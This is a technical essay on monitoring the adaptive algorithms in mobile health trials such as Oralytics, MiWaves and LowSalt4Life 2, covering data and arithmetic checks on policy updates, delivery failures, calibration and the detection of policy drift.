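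A very simple rule did much better by raising an alarm when the number of successes fell below half of the program's usual average. In the submarine game, it missed 7 percent of the failures, compared with 52 percent for the programs' own checks. Counting how often each check passed, as well as how often it failed, cut the misses to 15 percent. A general monitor that learned the normal range of many measurements missed few failures in this game, but it also raised alarms in 69 percent of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked.

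These percentages come from large, sudden failures in games and simulated services, which differ greatly from health trials, so they should not be applied to those trials. Still, the results support a different way of listing possible failures. Besides asking how each component might break, a team can ask what it would see if participants had stopped getting the intended treatment for any reason. In Oralytics, it would see fewer prompts on phones than the policy had assigned, fewer brushing records than usual, or declining app openings. A general monitor would be harder to use, because the policy in these trials is supposed to change.

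Counting how often each check runs would also have helped with the MiWaves puzzle. If the log showed that the software had checked every participant's weekly total and found no problems, the team could treat the absence of alarms as evidence that none had occurred. Before launch, a team can also test the alarm by entering a fictitious participant with 14 prompts in a week and confirming that the alarm reaches the person on duty.

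## Catching a bad update before it reaches participants

Most alarms go off when a failure is already affecting participants. A team can catch a bad update sooner, because it knows when each update will run and can examine the new policy before using it to make decisions. The published alarm lists for Oralytics and MiWaves covered updates that failed. But if an update had run normally on wrong data, no alarm would have gone off until the new policy's decisions looked odd.

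### One reward in the wrong unit

Suppose the algorithm has 200 correct rewards that average 100 seconds, for a total of 20,000. The next participant brushes for 120 seconds, but the system stores the session in milliseconds, as 120,000. The average becomes

(20,000 + 120,000) / 201 ≈ 697 seconds

If the software caps rewards at 180, as Oralytics capped brushing quality, the average becomes

(20,000 + 180) / 201 ≈ 100.4 seconds

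The correct average is 100.1, so the cap reduces the error from almost 600 seconds to 0.3.

The policy depends on the estimated benefit of a prompt, not on this average. In a simplified Oralytics model, where that benefit is the only unknown, an error in one reward moves the estimate by

shift = v × (a − π) × error / σ²

Here v is the variance of the estimate after the update, a is 1 if a prompt was sent and 0 if not, π is the probability of a prompt, and σ² is the noise variance. Trella and colleagues give σ² as 3,878 and a starting standard deviation of 17 seconds for the basic effect of a prompt. If the probability of a prompt is always 0.5, the standard deviation after 201 rewards is about 7.8 seconds, so v is about 61. A session recorded as 120,000 seconds after a prompt then raises the estimated benefit by about 940 seconds, while the capped version raises it by half a second.

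The standard deviation stays at 7.8 in both cases, because in this model it depends on the number of rows and the probabilities but not on the rewards. The algorithm therefore treats it as practically certain that a prompt adds almost 16 minutes of good brushing. It sends each participant a prompt with probability 0.8, which is within the permitted limits. If the faulty session had followed a decision to send nothing, the probability would be 0.2 for everyone.

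### Checking the data

An update starts by reading the table of past decisions, so the team should check the table first. Many columns have hard limits. In Oralytics, the action must be 0 or 1 and its probability between 0.2 and 0.8. With the provisional penalties, the reward can't be below −200 or above 180. MiWaves rewards can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

Each check needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Some software stores whole numbers in a format that only goes up to 32,767 and can turn larger numbers negative. A session length of 120,000 would become −11,072, and a check for overly long sessions would miss it.

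The number of rows is also predictable. With 25 people active for a full week, the Oralytics table should gain 25 × 14 = 350 rows, minus any documented exclusions. The table should never shrink, because every update uses the whole history.

Each decision point for each participant should appear only once in the data, because duplicates can distort the algorithm's results even if every value is correct. If a job runs twice and copies the entire table, the averages stay the same but the algorithm counts twice as much evidence. Once the data outweigh the starting values, this narrows the bell curve by about 30 percent and pushes the probabilities towards their limits.

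The MiWaves algorithm received duplicate or empty records before an update. The developers traced the problem to participants who had travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in. It affected fewer than 3 percent of decision points, so the team left those points out of the updates and postponed the fix.

Trella and colleagues recommend excluding corrupted data and, if necessary, postponing the update, but they give no rule for choosing between the two. Exclusion makes sense for an isolated bad row. If several bad rows have the same cause, postponement is safer because the fault may also have changed rows that look normal. The team should exclude only impossible values, because removing merely surprising ones, such as unusually long brushing sessions, could discard some of the best evidence that prompts work.

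### Checking the arithmetic

Even good data can produce a wrong policy if the calculation fails. Trella and colleagues name overflow (a number too large to store) as one possible cause. The software should confirm that every number in the new policy is finite before testing anything else.

The estimated variances and covariances also have to be mathematically possible. Suppose an update gives two coefficients a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 1.1. The variance of their difference would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 1.1 = −0.2, but a variance can't be negative. Software can rule out such cases by checking that the covariance matrix is *positive definite*, which means that every weighted combination of the coefficients has a variance above zero. It should also check that the noise variance is above zero.

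This last check matters in a trial like MiWaves, where only the daily update had a closed form. Every Sunday at 4 a.m., according to Ghosh and colleagues, the software also re-estimated the noise variance and the differences between participants by searching for the values that best fit the rewards. Such a search can stop too early or end at an impossible value.

Oralytics kept its noise variance fixed, which allows a stricter test. Every new row adds information, so the variance of the estimated benefit in any given state should never rise from one update to the next. If it does, rows are missing or their contents have changed.

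LowSalt4Life 2 estimated its coefficients by random sampling, so its team had to check whether the sampling had settled. The usual method is to run several chains of draws from different starting points and compare them. If two chains settle near 0.2 and two near 1.0, their average of 0.6 is far from where any of them settled.

### Comparing the new policy with the old one

The faulty reward of 120,000 passes all these arithmetic checks, but it makes the policy jump. To judge whether a jump is too large, a team needs to know how far a correct update could move the policy. For a model like the one in Oralytics, the answer is

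z = (m₁ − m₀) / √(v₀ − v₁)

where m₀ and v₀ are the centre and variance of the estimated benefit in one state before the update, and m₁ and v₁ are the same quantities afterwards. If the model is right, z follows a standard bell curve, so values beyond 3 or −3 are rare. The formula allows large changes when the new data carry a lot of information and only small ones when they carry little.

Suppose all 201 rewards in the example arrive in time for the first update. The variance falls from 289 to 61, so a typical change is √228, or about 15 seconds. The faulty reward moves the estimate by 940 seconds, which gives a z of about 62.

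The team should also calculate the new policy's probabilities for a fixed set of test states. After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues tracked the policy in 16 states, which varied by time of day (morning or evening), recent brushing (28 or 100 seconds), the share of recent decision points with a prompt (20 or 45 percent), and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. A similar set, with some extreme states added, would work before each activation. MiWaves has eight possible states, so software could check all 976 probabilities for its 122 participants.

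A change in these probabilities is usually easier to understand than a change in coefficients. For example, if all 16 states jump to 0.8 in the same week, the new policy no longer distinguishes between participants, and somebody should find out why.

Programming errors can cause similar trouble in trials that adapt how they assign patients to treatments. In *When randomisation goes horribly wrong*, Yelland, Lange and colleagues (2025) list them among seven broad types of major failure in assigning patients. They recommend having a second programmer review the code and running test assignments after every adaptation, and suggest using simulations to tell plausible patterns from probable errors.

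Test states can also reveal a policy that overreacts to correct data. Viele (2026), in *Response Adaptive Randomization*, describes an early update with only two patients per treatment. If both treatments work half the time, there is a 1 in 8 chance that one succeeds twice and the other fails twice. With the starting values in this example, the algorithm would then calculate a 98 percent probability that the treatment with two successes is better. It might stop assigning the other treatment and never collect the data needed to correct the error. Viele recommends waiting for more patients before the first update and running simulations before launch to find such problems.

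### Why a cap also hides the error

| Check | Reward stored as 120,000 | Reward capped at 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the raw measurement | Caught | Caught |
| Range of the final reward | Caught | Missed |
| Duplicates and row counts | Missed | Missed |
| Arithmetic | Missed | Missed |
| Size of the change | Caught | Missed |
| Test states | Caught | Missed |

The range check has to run on the raw measurement, before the cap. The cap protects the policy from a single bad value, but it also turns an impossible value into an ordinary one, so a faulty session then looks the same as one in which somebody really brushed well for three minutes.

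This matters more if the fault continues. Suppose a software change makes the system store every session in milliseconds. All sessions with any brushing would then become 180 seconds. In the Oralytics data, these sessions averaged about 131 seconds and made up 52 percent of decision points, so the overall average would rise from 69 to 94 seconds. The trial would appear to be going well, but the algorithm could no longer learn that a prompt made someone brush for longer, because sessions of 110 and 130 seconds would earn the same reward.

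A team that uses a cap should count how many values the cap changes at each update. A sudden rise in that count would reveal the fault even if nobody had set a sensible limit for the raw measurement.

### Refitting the model on another computer

The LowSalt4Life 2 team used a slower and more thorough check. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the team downloaded each model from the cloud, refitted it on a local computer and compared the results. Software produced a report for every participant at each update, and a data analyst checked it for signs of a bug. The team recorded any problem, with its date, as a deviation from the trial's protocol and logged the changes to the software.

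Two correct fits won't match exactly, because each uses different random draws. With 1,000 independent draws per fit, the two estimates of a coefficient's centre would typically differ by about 4 or 5 percent of its standard deviation. The team has to allow for this difference before treating a mismatch as a fault.

Refitting the model locally can reveal an interrupted cloud job or a different software version, but not bad data if both computers use the same table, since both would calculate an average of 697 seconds. It's worth having an analyst read the report as well as compare the numbers, because they may still notice that the result makes no sense.

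With about 100 participants and two updates each, the analyst had to read about 200 reports. The same practice in MiWaves would have produced 122 × 30 = 3,660 reports, which would take 305 hours to read at five minutes each. If 60 participants were active at once, the analyst would need five hours every day, starting after the 4 a.m. update, and many participants would have finished their morning check-in before the analyst reached their report.

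Gonzalez and colleagues accept that more frequent updates may rule out manual review, and recommend writing an automated review into the protocol. For daily updates, software could run the refit and all the earlier checks, and an analyst could read only the reports that contain something unusual. The analyst should also read a few ordinary reports chosen at random, in case the automated review is faulty.

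### The MiWaves memory failure

An update can also stop halfway. During the MiWaves trial, the cloud computer twice ran too low on memory. The backend controller malfunctioned, and the algorithm and its database crashed.

One crash interrupted the daily update before the software had marked it as successful, so the algorithm restarted with the parameters from before the crash. The next day's update succeeded, and the database recorded the time. Participants spent an extra day under a slightly older policy, which probably made little difference to them.

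The team increased the computer's memory and added a red alarm that emailed the controller's developers when memory use passed a threshold. The alarm later went off once, and the developers increased the memory again.

Trella and colleagues don't report what used up the memory, but the algorithm's design may have contributed. Its model has 24 coefficients for each participant, and the update uses a matrix with a row and a column for every coefficient of everyone who has ever joined. The matrix grows from 57,600 entries with 10 participants to about 8.6 million with 122. At that size it takes up roughly 69 megabytes, and the calculation may need several copies.

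The mark of success prevented a worse outcome. If the update had written its results directly over the old policy, the crash could have left the bell curves with new centres and old variances. The algorithm might then have restarted with a mixture of two policies, and its probabilities could still have been between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Activating a policy and going back

A new policy should take effect only once its update has completed. The simplest way to ensure this is to save each policy under a new number and leave the old one untouched. A separate database entry holds the number of the active policy, and the software changes that entry in a single step at the end of the update.

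In MiWaves, an update could be marked as finished even if its result was wrong. A safer system would switch to a new policy only after that policy had passed the data, arithmetic and test-state checks. The software should also record when each policy became active, because after a return to an earlier policy, the highest policy number is no longer the one in use.

Reverting to an earlier policy takes only a one-number change on the server, but other parts of the system may still hold the bad policy's decisions. In Oralytics, each schedule on a phone covers 14 days and is built with the policy current at the time. If the team withdrew a policy on Monday, a participant who had downloaded Sunday's schedule would keep following it until they opened the app again. A system like this has to finish its checks before it builds the next schedules, and it has to build new ones immediately after a policy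 is withdrawn.

The team also has to remove the cause of the bad update. Oralytics updated its policy every Sunday using all the data collected so far, so a row with a reward of 120,000 would produce another bad policy a week later if it stayed in the data. New data would dilute the error only slowly, and the estimated benefit of a prompt would still be about 24 seconds too high at the end of the trial.

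### When rejection freezes the policy

Rejecting every unusual update and keeping the last valid policy is convenient, but it can block large changes that are correct, even when the check works as designed. Suppose participants grow tired of prompts over a holiday. The next update sharply lowers the probabilities of sending a prompt, and the software rejects it. A week later, the new update uses the same data plus another week of similar results, so it differs even more from the old policy and the software rejects it again. Participants could keep getting unwanted prompts for the rest of the trial.

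A looser threshold reduces this risk. Oralytics ran for about 43 weeks, so checking 16 states at each weekly update would involve 688 comparisons. If the model were right, about two would exceed a z of 3 by chance, but on average only 0.04 would exceed 4. The faulty reward in the example gives a z of 62, so a threshold of 4 would easily catch it. Real data don't follow the model this closely, partly because one person's brushing sessions resemble each other. The team should therefore set the final threshold by running correct updates in the digital twin.

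Software can safely reject an update automatically if it contains an infinite number, a negative variance or two copies of the same decision, because no correct update does. If an update makes a large but possible change, a person should judge it. The software should alert someone, set a deadline for the decision and keep the old policy until it is made.

For harmless prompts, it seems reasonable to activate the new policy at the deadline if nobody has found a fault. A one-day delay in Oralytics affects two decision points per participant. If the new policy would have raised the probability of a prompt from 0.5 to 0.7, and a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing, the delay reduces each person's brushing by an average of 4 seconds. An indefinite delay would end the learning that the trial had registered as part of its treatment.

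The reviewer should look only for faults in the data, code or arithmetic. If staff can reject a policy because they disagree with it, their opinions become part of the treatment, and another team could not repeat the trial without the same staff. The protocol should list the permitted reasons for rejection, and the team should keep every rejected policy with the reason and the reviewer's name.

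## Finding errors in data and delivery

A policy that passes every check still can't help a participant whose phone never receives its decisions. The data the policy needs can also be lost before reaching it. Ghosh and colleagues warn that such failures can spread quickly and unnoticed when the algorithm's decisions shape the data it later learns from. All three trials had such failures, mostly where one team's software passed information to another's.

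### Missing app data in Oralytics

On November 25, 2023, the Oralytics algorithm stopped getting one participant's app data, so it couldn't determine whether this person had opened the app the day before. Trella and colleagues traced the problem to a limit on requests per minute to the backend controller. As more participants joined, the algorithm exceeded the limit, and the controller sent back an empty reply. The algorithm's software couldn't read the reply, which triggered an automatic email.

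The trial was then close to its peak of about 25 active participants. The failure lasted six days and affected 12 of the participant's 140 decision points. The published incident table dates some of these days to 2024, evidently a misprint. None of the accounts explains why only one person lost data. The software may have requested participants' data in a fixed order, so the same person was always last when it reached the limit. The developers of the algorithm and the controller agreed on a more efficient way to make requests. Another team could fetch everyone's data in a single request or spread the requests over several minutes.

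For two days in mid-December, the controller supplied malformed app data for a different participant. The same check detected the problem, and the two teams corrected the data.

The software detected both failures only because it couldn't read what it had received. If the controller had sent a valid but empty list, the software might have recorded that the participant hadn't opened the app. It would then have chosen actions based on a wrong state, without triggering an alarm. Each reply should therefore indicate whether the data are complete, so that missing data can't be mistaken for a lack of app openings.

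### Blank schedules

Early in the Oralytics trial, staff saw on their dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The teams had agreed beforehand whom to call, so the staff contacted the developers of both the controller and the algorithm. The algorithm had produced its schedules correctly, but the controller's time limit for receiving them ran out before they had all arrived. The controller then sent blank schedules to some phones. The controller's developers fixed the fault the next business day, and the algorithm's developers recorded which participants and decision points it had affected.

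A time limit that works in a pilot can fail in a larger trial. Suppose the controller waits 30 seconds for the schedules, which are built one at a time and take 3 seconds each. With nine participants, as in the Oralytics pilot, all the schedules arrive within 27 seconds, but with 15 participants, only ten arrive in time.

Software could have recognised the blank schedules without help from staff. A new participant's schedule covers 140 decision points, each with at least a 0.2 probability of a prompt, so the chance of a correct schedule with no prompts is less than 1 in 30 trillion. This reasoning doesn't work near the end of a participant's time in the trial, because on the last day only two decision points remain and a correct schedule can have no prompts up to 64 percent of the time. Software can instead check that the schedule lists an explicit action for every remaining decision point,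 which works on any day.

### Ranking by cause and ranking by harm

The green ranking of the blank schedules seems inconsistent with the 2026 guidelines, in which Trella and colleagues reserve green for failures that don't immediately affect participants or the algorithm. They also write that communication errors between software components can cause red failures by giving people an unreasonable number of prompts, which closely matches what happened.

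The green label is defensible. Trella and colleagues distinguish algorithm fidelity from *system fidelity*, which is how well all the parts of a trial work together. Their severity levels are mainly instructions to the people who maintain the algorithm, who had nothing to repair and only had to document the incident, as with any green failure.

The table below compares the published ranks with the ranks a team would assign under the same definitions if it considered only the effect on participants and data.

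| Incident | Main fault | Published rank | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit (Oralytics) | Exchange between algorithm and controller | Yellow | Yellow: prompts continued, but the algorithm couldn't learn from 12 decision points |
| Malformed app data (Oralytics) | Data from the controller | Yellow | Yellow, for the same reason |
| Blank schedules (Oralytics) | Controller | Green | Red: participants lost prompts |
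| Swapped actions (MiWaves) | Exchange between controller and algorithm | Yellow | Red: people got actions chosen for others |
| Missing data after travel (MiWaves) | Controller | Yellow | Yellow: the algorithm lost data and used wrong states |
| Failed data collection (LowSalt4Life 2) | Software update | None, but recorded as a protocol deviation | Red if nobody can recover the data |

The rank given to a failure affects how long participants wait for a fix. If staff discover blank schedules on a Friday afternoon and the developers return on Monday morning, each affected person can pass through five or six decision points without a prompt. If the failure were ranked red, someone would have to act immediately.

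Trella and colleagues' dated incident table covers problems that affected the algorithm's service, so it omits the blank schedules, the incident that most directly kept participants from getting prompts. The table is therefore an incomplete record of how reliably prompts were delivered. None of the published accounts gives the number of people affected.

### One person's action on another person's phone

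MiWaves recruited participants through social media advertisements, so fraud was foreseeable. Applicants had to pass several checks, including a test to keep out automated programs and a review of their internet addresses and social media accounts. Staff still discovered some fraudulent participants on the first day and removed them.

The algorithm never received this information. It kept the old list of participants while the controller used a shorter one, so one participant could get the action meant for another.

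Trella and colleagues don't describe exactly how the records became misaligned, but this can happen when a controller matches actions to people by their position in a list. Suppose the algorithm returns actions for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, in that order, but staff have just removed Ben from the controller's list. Carla then gets Ben's action and Dev gets Carla's.

Every action in this example is valid, so a check for impossible values would miss the mistake, and even comparing the actions might not reveal it. If each person has a 0.5 probability of a prompt, Ben's action and Carla's are the same half the time, so over a day with two decision points, there is a 25 percent chance that Carla gets all the correct actions.

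The developers fixed the fault within a day. They changed the controller and the algorithm so that the controller reported which participants were active, and then restarted the algorithm. For further protection, the team could attach the participant's identifier to every action and have the controller reject any action whose identifier doesn't match the phone it is about to contact. The team can test this before launch by removing a fictitious participant from the middle of the list.

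### A missed check-in that reversed morning and evening

A fault in the controller produced the empty and duplicate records that the MiWaves team excluded from its updates. When a participant travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in, the controller skipped the tasks it should have run for that decision point. This happened at no more than about 220 decision points, and the team did not fix the fault during the trial.

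The skipped tasks also caused errors in the recorded time of day. After an empty reply, the algorithm couldn't update its record of whether it was morning or evening for that participant, and all the later values were wrong too. This is probably the time-of-day bug that Ghosh and colleagues describe. If the algorithm simply alternated between the two, one missed step on day 10 could have reversed morning and evening at about 40 later decision points for that person. The algorithm would then have learned from evening check-ins as if they had happened in the morning. Excluding the one empty record would not have prevented this.

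The developers fixed the time-of-day error within two business days by having the controller send a time-of-day label with each message, so the algorithm no longer had to work it out from the previous decision. Other teams should also measure values directly where they can, because when each value is calculated from the previous one, errors carry forward. They can also compare the label with the phone's local time, which would immediately reveal an "evening" decision made at 8 a.m.

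### The software update in LowSalt4Life 2

In LowSalt4Life 2, software updates disrupted data collection. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the team found the problem through monitoring, fixed it within days, and recorded it as a protocol deviation. They believe that without such monitoring, a team would discover this kind of failure only after the trial had ended. They don't say which data the team lost or how many participants the problem affected.

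Data loss is harder to notice in this trial than in Oralytics because decision points come at irregular times. Someone who visits a grocery store or restaurant three times a week will often go three days without a visit, so a gap of that length in one phone's data is weak evidence of a fault.

Suppose 50 active people each make three visits a week. The system should record about 21 visits a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 if visits are independent. If an update stops data collection on half of the phones, the daily total falls to about 11. This is only 2.3 standard deviations below normal, so a cautious team might wait another day before investigating.

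Counting visits separately for each type of phone gives a much clearer answer. If the update stops only one type from recording visits, and 25 people use that type, their phones will record none when about 11 a day are expected. In a working system, the chance of a day with no visits from those phones is about 1 in 40,000. A team should therefore break down daily counts by phone type and app version, especially in the days after an update.

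### Comparing counts between databases

Most of these incidents would have shown up as a difference between two numbers that should have been equal. Trella and colleagues explain that the controller and the algorithm kept separate databases in both Oralytics and MiWaves, so a team can check one against the other. The table shows the daily counts for a trial like Oralytics with 25 active participants, ignoring anyone who joins or leaves that day.

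| What to count | Expected number | Incident that would have left a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants, in the controller's list and in the algorithm's | 25 in each | Fraudulent participants removed from one list |
| Participants with readable app data | 25 | Request limit and malformed data |
| Phones sent a schedule with the right number of decisions | 25 | Blank schedules |
| Completed records from the day's decision points | 50 | Skipped tasks after travel |

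In their 2024 framework, Trella and colleagues give comparing the two databases as an example of a check to make after the trial. By then it is too late to protect participants or to collect data that the system failed to save. In the Oralytics trial, an engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, who account for 980 decision points, about 9 percent of the trial's total. It is unclear from the published accounts when the team noticed the fault or whether a daily comparison would have revealed it, but comparing a few totals every night takes almost no effort.

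Some gaps in the data are filled later because the data arrive late. For example, an Oralytics participant may not dock the toothbrush until the next day. The team can separate late data from lost data by counting twice, once just before the decision that needs the data and again a few days later. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a similar plan for the forthcoming ADAPT trial, which will use an algorithm to help people stay physically active. The plan includes monitoring whether data are available, how late they arrive, how states are constructed, the weekly updates, the action-selection probabilities and the use of fallbacks. After the trial, the researchers intend to study how data quality affected the policy.

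### Matching identities

Two databases can have the same total but different records. If one participant's record is missing and another's appears twice, the total is still correct. The MiWaves controller returned both empty and duplicate data.

To find such errors, software can give each decision a key made up of the participant's identifier and the number of the decision point, and then compare the keys in the two databases. It should report:

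- keys that appear in only one database
- keys that appear more than once
- matching keys with different actions, probabilities or times

With 25 active participants there are only 50 keys a day, so a person can investigate every mismatch.

The comparison works only if each database gets the participant's identity independently. Suppose the controller assigns Ben's action to Carla and then reports it to the algorithm under Carla's name. If the algorithm copies this report over its own record, both databases will list Ben's action for Carla, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The algorithm should keep the action it chose for Carla, along with the other fields the recording plan requires, and the controller's report should go in a separate column.

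### Comparing intended and delivered actions

Even when the databases match, they may not reflect what happened on the phone. The most direct check is whether the phone scheduled each prompt that the algorithm chose. The Oralytics dashboard already contained the scheduling results needed for this check.

If the algorithm's individual choices aren't available, the team can apply the z test for broken software to the prompts that phones delivered. Suppose phones delivered 80 prompts at 200 decision points, and the intended probability was 0.5 at each. The expected number is 200 × 0.5 = 100, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. Therefore

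z = (80 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ −2.8

If everything works, a result at least this far from zero occurs roughly once in 200 tests. Such a result is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. With 25 active participants, 200 decision points take four days, so a trial as long as Oralytics contains about 75 four-day periods. Even with no faults, about a third of such trials would produce at least one result this extreme.

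The test is also rather weak. Suppose a fault loses one prompt in five, so that phones deliver 80 on average instead of 100. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at 78 or fewer, so it has only about a 41 percent chance of catching the fault in four days. Comparing each action the algorithm chose with what the phone delivered would reveal about 20 missing prompts in the same data. If the algorithm chose 100 prompts and the phones delivered 80, the fault is in delivery. If the algorithm chose only 80, the cause is either chance or a fault in its random draws.

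### The LowSalt4Life 2 calibration check

A single total can hide errors that cancel out, such as too many notifications in one situation and too few in another. The LowSalt4Life 2 team therefore checked *calibration*, meaning whether notifications assigned a probability of 0.7, for example, went out about 70 percent of the time.

The team sorted all decision points by assigned probability into bins 0.05 wide. For each bin, it calculated the share of decision points at which the system had sent a notification, with a 95 percent confidence interval. It then checked whether the interval contained the bin's midpoint. Three bins failed, and the team judged this acceptable.

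That was probably reasonable. There are 18 such bins between 0.05 and the trial's cap of 0.95. Even in a perfect system, each interval has about a 5 percent chance of missing its target, so about one bin should fail, and the chance of three or more failures is about 6 percent.

The midpoint may also have caused some of the failures, because the assigned probabilities in a bin needn't average to it. Suppose the top bin runs from 0.90 to 0.95 and contains 1,000 decision points, all with an assigned probability at the 0.95 cap. A working system will send notifications at about 95 percent of them, with an interval of roughly 93.6 to 96.4 percent. The midpoint is 92.5 percent, so the bin fails although nothing is wrong. More data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows but the midpoint doesn't move. The mean of the assigned probabilities in the bin is a better target.

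Small bins have a different problem. If a bin contains ten decision points, each with a 0.95 probability of a notification, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten produce one. When they do, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width at 100 percent, and the bin fails again. The team can avoid both problems by calculating z separately for each bin, using the assigned probability at every decision point.

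The pattern across bins can help identify a fault. The table shows the share of decision points that would have a prompt if one in five prompts were lost, or if one in five actions came from another participant whose probability averages 0.5.

| Assigned probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in five lost | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| One action in five from someone else | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

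Lost prompts lower every bin. Swapped actions pull high and low bins towards the middle and may leave the overall total unchanged. An unrecorded fallback with a probability of 0.5 produces the same pattern, so the team would have to check the identifiers to tell the two errors apart.

Gonzalez and colleagues don't say which three bins failed, by how much, or what would have been unacceptable. The later analysis weights each decision by the inverse of its probability, so the size of an error and the probability at which it occurs both matter. If the true probability of a notification is 0.025 lower than recorded, a decision to send nothing gets a weight of 2 instead of about 1.9 when the recorded probability is 0.5. When the recorded probability is 0.95, the weight is 20 instead of about 13. A team should therefore set its tolerance before the trial and make it stricter near the cap, where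 a small error can distort the results most.

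## Telling policy drift from learning

A system can deliver every action correctly while its policy drifts away from what helps participants. Alarms for software failures don't go off, because the software is still working. The 2026 monitoring guidelines from Trella and colleagues cover only technological failures of learning, not distribution shift (a change in the people or conditions behind the data). Detecting policy drift therefore requires other methods, most of them statistical.

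Drift is hard to tell from learning because a learning policy is meant to change. If the probability of a morning prompt falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over two months, the algorithm may have learned that morning prompts don't help, or it may have followed noise, and the probabilities would look the same in both cases.

### Why a policy drifts

Chance alone can produce a convincing trend. Each update in Oralytics uses all the earlier data, so chance results early on affect the estimate for weeks. In a long series of pure noise, the running average has about a 41 percent chance of spending at least 90 percent of the time on the same side of zero. On a chart, that looks like an algorithm that learned the answer early.

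Habituation is harder to classify. If participants tire of prompts, the algorithm should lower the probability of sending them, but it may do so too slowly if it doesn't distinguish early responses from late ones. Oralytics fits one model to the whole history, and its state doesn't include how long someone has been in the trial. If prompts added 10 seconds of brushing for 20 weeks and then stopped working, the estimated benefit would still be 8 seconds five weeks later and would take another 15 weeks to fall to 5. The policy would hardly change even though the responses had, which can do as much harm as drift.

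*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) tests an algorithm that models how people tire of messages and recover. In one set of simulations, ordinary Thompson sampling, which assumes that responses never change, did worst. Another simulation, of messages encouraging office workers to sit less, ran for 1,000 decisions, while an Oralytics participant had 140. A short trial may therefore not have enough data to fit such a model to each person.

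A change in the mix of participants can also change the policy, even when nobody's response has changed. Suppose prompts add 20 seconds for forgetful people and nothing for everyone else. If 70 percent of early recruits are forgetful but only 30 percent of later ones are, the average benefit falls from 14 seconds to 6. A pooled algorithm will then prompt the forgetful people less, although prompts still help them just as much.

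The policy's own choices can cause changes too. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) cites earlier work on this problem, known as "active non-stationarity". For example, frequent prompts may tire people, so the estimated benefit falls and the policy sends fewer. People then recover, the estimate rises and the policy sends more. This cycle could continue for months without any software fault.

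A model that is too simple may never settle. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical result for a common bandit algorithm that fits straight lines to a curved relationship. Even under identical conditions, the algorithm can reach different probabilities for the same state each time it runs, because the best-fitting line depends on which states the data come from, which the policy helps determine. The smooth function in Oralytics was a response to this kind of instability. According to the paper, algorithms with partial pooling, like the one in MiWaves, still need closer analysis.

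### When opening the app stops measuring health

In LowSalt4Life 2, the algorithm's reward was based on whether the participant opened the app. Gonzalez and colleagues expected this proxy to fail in the final month for participants who had made a habit of choosing low-salt food.

The invented figures below show how far the reward and the health benefit can separate.

| | First month, without and with a notification | Sixth month, without and with a notification |
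|---|---|---|
| Participant opens the app | 20% and 40% | 5% and 8% |
| Participant chooses low-salt food | 30% and 40% | 60% and 70% |

The notification adds 10 percentage points to low-salt choices in both months. But its effect on the reward has dropped from 20 points to 3, so the reward favors sending it much less strongly.

The trial's model had extra terms that switched on after day 56 and day 112, so it could learn that notifications worked differently later on. This is a sensible way to handle habituation, because the algorithm doesn't have to average early and late responses. If the proxy has failed, though, the same terms let the algorithm reach the wrong policy sooner. The terms also depend on other people's data at first, because when a participant reaches the two-month update, all the data about later months come from people who enrolled earlier.

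App openings alone can't distinguish someone who has lost interest from someone who has succeeded, so the team needs a second measure. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against using answers to questions about food as the reward, partly because of the burden on participants, but monitoring needs far fewer answers. With 50 active participants making three visits a week, asking a question at one visit in ten would produce up to 15 answers a week. After eight weeks, the team would know the share of low-salt choices to within about 9 percentage points, assuming people answered honestly. If app openings had fallen while that share held steady, the reward would be the most likely problem.

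The LowSalt4Life 2 team plans to examine its proxy after the trial, which may improve the next trial but is too late to improve this one. MiWaves has a similar weakness, because a participant who has cut down on cannabis may see less reason to check in.

### How much data it takes to see a change

Every method for finding drift in the effect of prompts runs into the same limit. If the reward has standard deviation σ and the policy prompts with probability p at n decision points, the standard error of the estimated effect is

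σ / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With a standard deviation of 60 seconds and p = 0.5, the standard error is 120/√n seconds. The assumed standard deviation is realistic, since brushing in the Oralytics trial typically varied by about 62 seconds (one standard deviation) within each participant. A 10-second effect equals two standard errors when n is 576. Oralytics had about 50 decision points a day at its peak, so the pooled data would take 12 days to reach that number. A single participant has only 140 decision points over 70 days, which gives a standard error of about 10 seconds, as large as the effect.

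Two standard errors is also a low bar, since a real 10-second effect would clear it only half the time. An 80 percent chance of detection takes about 1,130 decision points, or 23 days. Other questions need more data still, even at the low bar:

| What the team wants to detect | Decision points needed | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-second effect | 576 | 12 |
| The same effect when p is 0.2 or 0.8 | 900 | 18 |
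| A 5-second effect | 2,304 | 46 |
| A 10-second fall in the effect between two equal periods | 2,304 | 46 |
| A 10-second difference in the effect between two equal groups | 2,304 | 46 |
| A 10-second effect in each of 16 equally common states, estimated separately | 9,216 | 184 |

The fourth row is the most relevant because drift is a change in an effect. Even with everyone's data combined, a prompt can lose its entire benefit and the loss can go undetected for weeks.

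These figures are minimums because they treat decision points as independent. In a pooled trial, each person's prompts depend on everyone else's data, and Gazi and colleagues explain that this dependence makes later estimates less certain. A team should therefore look for drift mainly across groups of participants. For a single Oralytics participant, only an effect of 20 seconds or more would be detectable by the end of the trial.

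### Comparing the policy with simulated ones

The team can monitor the probabilities without collecting new data from participants. Before launch, the team runs the digital twin many times and records the probability for each test state after every update. The middle 95 percent of the simulated values gives an expected range for each week, and the team can plot the real policy's probabilities against it.

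Comparing the real policy with ranges from several variants is more useful than comparing it with just one. If the policy stays inside the range from a variant in which prompts have no effect, the team has no good evidence that the algorithm has learned anything in that state. If it leaves that range but follows the range for strong habituation, participants may be tiring of the prompts.

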